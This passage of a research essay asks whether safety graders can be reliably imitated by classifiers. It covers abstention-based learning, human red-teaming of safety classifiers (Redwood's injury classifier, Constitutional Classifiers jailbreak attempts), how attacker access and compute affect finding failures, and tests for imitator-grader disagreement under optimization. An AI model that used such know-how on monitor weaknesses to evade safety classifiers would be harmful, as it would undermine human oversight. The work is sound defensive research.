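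The computation can also be very hard. Rejectron must repeatedly find the rule in the class that best fits a set of labels, even when no rule fits them perfectly. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) note in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that, without assumptions about the inputs, researchers believe PQ learning takes exponential time even for weighted votes. Linear programming can learn weighted votes easily when the source is fixed and the verdicts are noiseless. The time for PQ learning is expected to grow roughly as e^(√n) for n features, or about 10⁴³ steps for 10,000 features.

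Goel and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the training inputs follow a simple distribution, such as independent yes/no features that are each present half the time. Test inputs can still come from anywhere. Their algorithm looks for a polynomial of the features that is much larger on the test inputs than it should be on ordinary ones, then rejects the inputs where it is largest. For question trees with s leaves and n features, the running time is about n raised to a power proportional to log(s/ε). Even if the constant of proportionality is 1, a tree with 32 leaves and 1,000 features would take about 10¹⁹ steps for ε = 5%. Real AI outputs also don't have independent features.

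Three 2026 papers continue this work, but none of their methods has been shown to work for a language model judging free text. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* trains a classifier by polynomial regression, then uses unlabeled examples from both sources to decide which inputs to accept. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* includes a PQ learner that handles weighted votes and can also make queries. *Learning When to Stop* applies the idea to a system that imitates an expert's actions and hands control back in unfamiliar conditions.

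Kalai and Kanade use a simpler measure, the average loss per input, where a wrong judgment counts as 1 and an abstention as α. If an adversary alters a share q of a test batch, their method keeps the average loss below αq plus a term proportional to (d × log n)/n, where n is here both the number of training verdicts and the size of the batch. This is essentially the loss a developer would incur if told which inputs were altered. With α = 0.1, q = 10%, the same toy class and 100,000 verdicts, the limit is about 0.015 per input. An imitator that judged every input and got all the altered ones wrong would have an average loss of at least 0.10.

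Abstention and retraining support each other, because the inputs the imitator declines to judge go to the grader, whose verdicts become training data. But if the imitator abstained on 1% of the answers from a service that gives 100 million a day, human graders would have to do a million reviews a day, at a cost of $1 million to more than $10 million. An attacker could also flood the service with strange inputs to keep the reviewers busy.

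### Safety classifiers under human attack

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. They paid contractors to look for injuries it missed, added these to the training data and repeated the process. This extra training increased the time a contractor took to find a new failure from about 20 minutes to about 44, and from 13 minutes to 26 when the contractor had a software tool to help. Performance on ordinary stories did not change.

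Retraining therefore made attacks take about twice as long but did not stop them. At 44 minutes per failure, 100 people working eight-hour days would still find about 1,100 failures a day. Performance on ordinary stories did not change, so a developer who measured only that would have seen no difference between the two versions.

More recent classifiers have done much better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for help with dangerous weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts to defeat an early version, nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, but a later one increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version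 for about a week, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels.

These results show that some classifiers can take far more effort to attack than others, and that people can find failures through ordinary ingenuity, without solving any problem that cryptographers consider hard. The results don't measure disagreement with a fixed grader, and we can't compare the two studies directly because they defined failure differently.

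### Computing power, access and attempts

How much an adversary needs depends on the kind of mistake the imitator makes.

| Where the imitator fails | What the adversary needs | Do fresh verdicts help? |
|---|---|---|
| A simple rule that rarely mattered in training | One example, found by luck, search or insight | Yes, often very quickly |
| A pseudorandom rule on outputs that are easy to produce | A way to produce them, but no key | Only on the exact outputs graded |
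| Blum's sequence of tickets | The secret seed | Not with earlier tickets |
| An evasive set | More computing power than any efficient generator, except for memorized members | Yes, the imitator can remember them |

Limits on the adversary's computing power fully protect the developer only in the last case, and nobody has shown that a real safety grader has hard inputs of that kind. The failures that contractors found at Redwood were probably closer to the first case, because retraining helped and people could produce them in under an hour. Assuming that the adversary is efficient gives no protection against failures like these.

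Access matters more, because an attacker with a copy of the imitator can test millions of candidates in private, leaving the developer nothing to learn from or investigate until the attacker uses one. An attacker who can only reach it through a monitored service reveals something with every attempt. The attacker also has to recognize when the imitator's verdict is wrong. For most harmful requests this is easy, because the attacker can see whether the answer is useful.

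The number of attempts matters most when the attacker has no better method than trial and error. The chance of success is then at most the number of attempts times the disagreement rate, as with best-of-n sampling. Insight or a good search method can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed, so we can't use a low disagreement rate on ordinary outputs to predict how many an attack will take.

The number of successes the adversary needs also matters. PQ learning limits only the share of inputs the imitator gets wrong, so an error rate of 1% on a batch of 100,000 still allows 1,000 mistakes. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, where each mistake does little harm. If a single answer could help someone build a weapon, the developer needs a guarantee about every input the adversary can reach, and none of these methods provides one for a language model.

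## What evidence would show that a particular grader is effectively learnable?

Calling a grader effectively learnable is informative only if some result could show that it isn't. A developer who sets the definition after seeing the results can usually find some model, set of outputs and error rate for which the grader qualifies. The developer can avoid this by fixing all five parts of the definition before testing: the learner (including its pretrained model, its training procedure and how often it may abstain), the number of verdicts, the input source, the selection pressure and the highest acceptable disagreement rate.

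For example, a developer might claim that a specific 8-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on 100,000 verdicts from the company's safety reviewers, will disagree with those reviewers on at most 1% of test answers. Each test answer would be the one the model scores highest out of 1,000 from this month's version of the chatbot. If the claim fails, the developer can try a larger model or buy more verdicts, but that would be a new claim and would need new test data.

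Sandoval and Topcu describe a commitment of this kind for safety classifiers. The company promises that its classifier will agree at some minimum rate with a reference grader that applies the company's written policy. This promise is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system will avoid unacceptable outcomes. The company has to keep checking that the promise holds, because the inputs change as users and attackers change.

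### Repeat gradings

The developer first needs to know how many of an imitator's errors are unavoidable for any imitator. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), an earlier version of the paper on completeness, that averaging many responses to the same question estimates this well only when the dataset is large compared with the number of different questions. Almost every chatbot answer is different, so the developer has to have the grader grade some answers again, preferably after human graders have had time to forget them.

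Grading each answer twice is not enough to estimate the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach in predicting the grader's verdicts. For a grader that repeats 82% of its yes-or-no verdicts, the ceiling is 90% if every verdict is equally noisy, but only 82% if the grader is certain about some answers and guesses at random on the rest. A third grading doesn't help, because all three verdicts match on 73% of answers in both cases. With four gradings, the verdicts split two against two on 4.9% of answers if the noise is even, and on 13.5% if the grader is guessing on some of them. In a sample of 500 answers, that is about 24 splits versus about 68, a large enough difference to distinguish the two cases.

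The ceiling can also differ between input sources. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the same model's completeness changed with the games people played. The developer should therefore have some inputs from every source in the claim graded more than once, including optimized outputs, which people may find harder to judge.

Repeat gradings show nothing about how complicated the grader's rule is. A keyword filter and a pseudorandom function both repeat every verdict.

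### Predicting the next point on the learning curve

The developer can train imitators on 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 of the grader's verdicts, write down a prediction of how accurate an imitator trained on 100,000 will be, and then train one to check. If accuracy rises with the number of verdicts, this shows that the grader is not pseudorandom on most ordinary outputs. A correct prediction also gives the developer some reason to use the trend when deciding how many more verdicts to buy.

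This requires a large test set, because each doubling of the training data has typically added only one or two points of accuracy for human graders. With 50,000 test verdicts, chance moves the result by about 0.2 points in either direction.

A wrong prediction counts against the claim that a grader is effectively learnable only if the learner's accuracy is lower than the developer predicted. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with many separate concepts, each of which the learner must see at least once. If a grader's guidelines have 50 equally common clauses, the learner needs about 225 relevant examples on average to see them all. It may improve faster as it meets the last few, so its accuracy could rise more than the developer predicted.

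The learning curve can't reveal rare failures, because it averages over all the outputs in the test set.

### New topics, authors and AI systems

If the test set comes from the same topics, writers and AI systems as the training data, an imitator can do well by learning patterns specific to them. The developer can check for this by leaving a whole topic, one group of writers, or the newest AI system out of the training data, and then testing on what was left out.

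Sandoval and Topcu did this with ten categories of harm, leaving each one out of the training data for the probes that correct the classifier Llama Guard 3. On these categories, the corrected classifier let unsafe content through at rates between 10.5% and 40.9% and wrongly blocked harmless content at rates of at most 7%. The error rates could be higher for an entirely new kind of harm, since Llama Guard 3 may have been trained on material similar to these categories.

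They then ran 100 simulated episodes, ten for each category, in which the new material gradually entered the traffic. Retraining the probes on fresh verdicts restored performance to within a set tolerance of its earlier level in 79 episodes, and in 87 when they allowed more verdicts. This suggests that most of the gaps came from missing examples rather than rules that are hard to learn.

This kind of test covers only the differences the developer thought to hold out. Ten categories from one dataset tend to be written in a similar style, so an imitator may do well on a new category and still fail on a new style of writing.

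### Different random seeds

A developer can find errors without new verdicts from the grader by comparing two imitators that differ only in their random seeds. If their yes-or-no verdicts differ on 6% of outputs, one of them must be wrong each time, so on average they disagree with the grader on at least 3% of outputs. The developer can run this test on millions of outputs and use the results to decide which outputs to send to the grader.

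Raw scores are harder to compare. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a request leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so two reward models can give very different scores and still agree on every preference. To prevent this, the researchers trained their models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and compared their scores for the same answers. On four sets of benchmark questions, including one about safety, the variance of these scores ranged from 3 to 14. Some of this variance could come from harmless offsets between the models' scores. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) also compares the difference in score between two answers to the same request, which an offset can't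 change.

Agreement between seeds is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because imitators with similar designs can all learn the same shortcut. The ones trained on GPT-4's verdicts seem to have done so.

### A paid search for disagreements

The developer can also pay people for each output they find on which the imitator and the grader disagree. These people should have at least as much access to the imitator as a real attacker would, possibly including a copy of it.

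The grader has to give fresh verdicts on whatever the searchers find, because the searchers' own opinions don't count. One verdict per output is not enough if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the searchers submit 1,000 outputs that the imitator passes, and the grader's settled opinion is that 10 of them are unsafe. A grader with a 5% error rate will flag about 59, about 50 of them by mistake. Regrading the flagged outputs removes most of the false alarms. The developer should also mix in ordinary outputs so that reviewers don't become suspicious of everything.

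The search measures how much time or money it takes to find a disagreement, not how common disagreements are. If each one takes 20 minutes to find, the imitator isn't ready for hostile users, however well it does on random outputs. If retraining on the disagreements already found makes new ones much harder to find, the developer is probably removing ordinary gaps. A search that finds nothing shows only that the searchers couldn't find a disagreement with the time and tools they had.

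### Testing under best-of-1,000

The most direct test is to optimize outputs against the imitator and have the grader judge the results. We can estimate how many verdicts this takes for a specific claim, such as that the imitator will be wrong about at most 1% of answers after best-of-1,000 selection.

One approach relies on the best-of-n bound. It guarantees an error rate of at most 1% after selection if the disagreement rate on ordinary candidates is at most 0.01/1,000, or 10⁻⁵. If the true rate is higher than that, the chance of seeing no disagreements in N random verdicts is less than

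(1 − 10⁻⁵)^N.

To be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 verdicts without a single disagreement, or about 474,000 if the plan allows for one.

An imitator with a true disagreement rate of one in a million, ten times better than necessary, would still have a 26% chance of failing this test by disagreeing at least once in 300,000 verdicts. At the prices given earlier, the verdicts would cost $300,000 to more than $3 million from people, or under $3,000 from a model.

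The other approach is to test the selected answers. The chatbot writes 1,000 answers to each of 300 requests, the imitator picks one answer per request, and the grader judges only those 300. If the grader agrees with the imitator on all 300, the error rate after selection is below 1% with 95% confidence. This takes a thousandth as many verdicts.

The result that needs fewer verdicts applies only to this chatbot, this imitator and this method of selection. The result from 300,000 random verdicts covers any way of choosing one answer from 1,000 candidates, even if someone seeks out the imitator's mistakes. Neither covers reinforcement learning, which can make particular answers far more than 1,000 times as likely. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should collect verdicts at several stages of training, including some beyond the planned stopping point.

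### What a noisy grader can support

If a person records the wrong verdict 10% of the time, an imitator can't match 300,000 of their recorded verdicts without a disagreement. Even a perfect imitator of the person's judgment would appear to disagree with about 30,000 of those verdicts, give or take about 160 by chance. A true disagreement rate of 10⁻⁵ would add only two or three, too few to detect against that variation.

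Panels can reduce the noise if their members make independent mistakes. With 23 people who are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 2 million answers. The developer would then expect 0.14 false disagreements in 300,000 answers, but would need 6.9 million individual verdicts.

Regrading only the answers on which the first verdict differs from the imitator's costs much less. A first verdict will miss 10% of the real disagreements, so the developer needs to start with about 333,000 answers instead of 300,000. About 33,000 of these will then need 19 more verdicts each. That brings the total to about 970,000 verdicts, which would cost around $1 million to more than $10 million.

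Real mistakes are not independent, though, and many safety questions have no settled answer. People were almost evenly split on about a quarter of the chatbot conversations that Aroyo and colleagues studied. Another panel of 23 could easily reach the opposite verdict on such a conversation, so a claimed disagreement rate of 10⁻⁵ would have no clear meaning. The developer could limit the claim to answers on which people clearly agree, or have the imitator predict the share of people who would flag each answer.

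Human panels are better suited to the test on 300 selected answers. With 11 independent verdicts on each answer, the chance that noise produces a false disagreement is less than 9%. That takes 3,300 verdicts, which would cost from about $3,300 to more than $33,000. A judge model that always repeats its verdicts could supply all 300,000 verdicts, but the result would apply to the judge rather than to people.

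### Planting a hard rule

Passing these tests is reassuring only if they would have detected a problem. The developer can check this by hiding a hard-to-learn rule in a gold grader. For example, on the 2% of outputs that mention medication, the modified grader could compute a code from the exact text and a secret key, and reverse its usual verdict whenever the code is odd.

This grader would always give the same verdict on the same output, but an imitator could only guess on outputs about medication, so the imitator's accuracy would level off at about 99%. A paid search should quickly find disagreements on those outputs, and training the imitator on thousands more verdicts about medication should not improve its guesses. If the people running the tests don't notice any of this, they would probably miss a similar rule in a real grader. The developer can then reduce the affected share of outputs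 to 0.1% and 0.01% to see how small a region the tests can detect.

It also helps to plant a simple rule that rarely applies, such as flagging any mention of one particular chemical. The tests should find this rule too, and the errors should disappear after retraining. Otherwise, the tests can't distinguish a rule that is hard to learn from one that had too few training examples. This control is limited because a real grader could be hard to learn in ways that nobody thought to plant.

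*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) ran a simpler control on Anthropic's preference data. It randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of the training pairs, then measured the reward models' accuracy and the average gap between the two answers' scores. The two measures responded differently, so a developer who tracked only one could miss a lot of damage. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the gap for a model with 86 million parameters, while for one with 2 billion it took about 33%.

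### The cost of coding verdicts

Accuracy is a fairly crude measure of what an imitator has learned. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that a classifier can be about as accurate on randomly assigned word labels as on real grammatical ones. It suggests measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels.

Donoway and colleagues explain one way to do this as a message between two people. Both have the outputs and identical copies of an imitator, but only the sender has the grader's verdicts. For each output, the imitator assigns probability p to the grader's verdict, and the sender sends that verdict using log₂(1/p) bits. Both people then train their copies on the verdict and move on to the next output.

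Encoding a verdict takes 1 bit if the imitator gives it a probability of 50%, 0.15 bits at 90%, and 3.3 bits at 10%. The total is the sequential code length, usually called the prequential code length. Researchers save time by retraining the model at intervals rather than after every label. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used this method on labels for images of handwritten digits and compressed them to about 2% of their original size.

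Part of the code length reflects noise that no amount of training would remove. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the number of bits the final model would need for the same number of fresh verdicts:

excess = (sequential code length) − n × (final bits per verdict).

Suppose the first 10,000 verdicts take an average of 0.80 bits each to encode, the next 90,000 take 0.50, and the final imitator needs 0.47 bits for each new verdict, roughly what 10% noise would imply. The total is 53,000 bits, which is 6,000 more than all 100,000 verdicts would take at 0.47 bits each. The imitator has therefore extracted less than a kilobyte of useful structure from the verdicts.

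Researchers had long treated the excess as a rough measure of how much information a trained network contains. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives this a rigorous basis by proving that the expected excess is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured against the weights the same training procedure tends to produce on those inputs.

If a grader flips a coin, the expected excess is zero, because nothing the imitator learns helps it predict new verdicts. A large excess therefore shows that there is something to learn. A small excess may mean that the pretrained model could already predict the grader's verdicts well, or that the imitator failed to learn the grader's standard. A developer who knows how noisy the grader is can usually distinguish these cases by the imitator's final loss per verdict.

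The excess also depends on the learner and barely reflects rare rules. Donoway and colleagues show that if a rule applies to a share π of outputs and saves Δ bits on each, it improves the average by only about π × Δ bits. A rule that saves 1 bit on one output in a thousand would save about 100 bits over 100,000 verdicts, which is easy to miss beside an excess of 6,000. Their examples are simple mathematical models rather than experiments on graders.

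### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a more formal way to separate structure from apparent randomness. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

(length of the program) + (expected bits to encode the data using it).

The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. The expected number of bits needed to encode the data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that learner. For verdicts, a developer would need a second version of the definition, which covers predicting labels from inputs.

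Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A pseudorandom grader would therefore look like someone flipping a coin by either measure, although we could distinguish the two by having each grade the same items again. An observer with unlimited time could reduce the generator's whole output to a short program and a seed.

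The researchers illustrated this with three simple rules for updating a row of 64 black or white cells. Each rule sets a cell's next color from its current color and those of its two neighbors. They applied each rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first one:

- Rule 15 had little structure and little apparent randomness, and the models soon predicted it perfectly.
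- Rule 30 looked completely random, and the models made no progress.
- Rule 54 had a lot of structure and some apparent randomness, and the models kept improving with more computing power.

All three rules are deterministic and equally short, so neither the length of a grader's rule nor the consistency of its verdicts shows how much a particular learner can learn from that grader.

Nobody can search through every program, so researchers estimate epiplexity from neural networks. The easiest estimate is the excess code length, but it is not rigorous, because there may be no program of that length that runs within the time limit. Another method trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up the differences between their predictions. This gives an explicit description of the second network, but it typically takes 2 to 10 times as long. The excess code length is usually several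 times larger than the second estimate, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

The information a learner already has also matters. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, points out that the epiplexity of simulated prices can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. Similarly, an imitator with the grader's written guidelines in its prompt may have much less to learn from the verdicts. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), which applies epiplexity to how networks represent data, notes that existing methods of estimating it take too much computation to guide training directly.

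As of October 2026, no one appears to have applied sequential code length or epiplexity to safety verdicts. The closest work uses a related measure called usable information, the average number of bits a given type of model saves by seeing the input. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) found 0.649 bits in tweets that people had labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. A list of offensive words alone provided 0.563 bits, or 87% of the total. In Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, swear words helped predict people's choices but were not enough by themselves.

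Zhang and colleagues also used the measure to find comparisons that misled the model. Removing these from the harmlessness data raised a language model's accuracy on one measure of preference from 60.4% to 64.6%. This may help training, but someone testing learnability should keep such comparisons and regrade them, because they could be mistakes by the grader or signs of a rule the model hasn't learned.

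### Tests on real graders so far

Researchers have already run versions of most of these tests, usually for other purposes.

| Test | Examples with real graders | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat gradings | Aroyo and colleagues; Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | Only 19 people returned in the first; the second covers judge models |
| Learning curves | Stiennon and colleagues; Bai and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Mostly summaries, helpfulness and forum votes |
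| Held-out topics | Sandoval and Topcu | The reference grader was a language model |
| Different seeds | Eisenstein and colleagues | Does not reveal shared errors |
| Paid search | Ziegler and colleagues | Covered only injuries in stories |
| Optimized outputs | Stiennon and colleagues; Eisenstein and colleagues | Covered summaries and helpfulness; models judged the outputs in the second |

The most thoroughly studied graders are the people who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues. There is a learning curve for their verdicts, and Eisenstein and colleagues later used the same data to compare reward models trained with different random seeds. Stiennon and colleagues also had people judge summaries optimized to different degrees against a reward model. The summaries improved at first, then got worse even though the reward model predicted further gains. The reward model therefore imitated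 people's judgments well enough for light optimization but not for heavy optimization. The verdicts were about the quality of summaries, so they don't show whether a safety grader would give similar results.

### Results that would count against learnability

Some failures would be much stronger evidence against a claim than others. An imitator that misses a new topic and learns it from a few hundred examples has shown only that its training data was incomplete. The following results would be more serious:

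- The grader repeats its verdicts reliably, but larger imitators with more data stay well below the noise ceiling.
- Errors on one kind of output persist after the imitator has trained on thousands of fresh verdicts about that kind of output.
- After several rounds of retraining, searchers find new disagreements as quickly as before.
- Each time the developer retrains the imitator and optimizes against it again, the error rate on the selected outputs is just as high.

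Even then, the developer should check whether the imitator is missing information. The developer can do this by showing another trained reviewer exactly what the imitator sees and asking them to predict the grader's verdicts. If the reviewer does much better, the imitator has the information it needs but is failing to use it. If the reviewer also fails, the grader may be relying on records, tools or instructions that neither of them has. A rule that is computationally hard to learn becomes a likely explanation only if the errors continue after the developer has supplied all of these.
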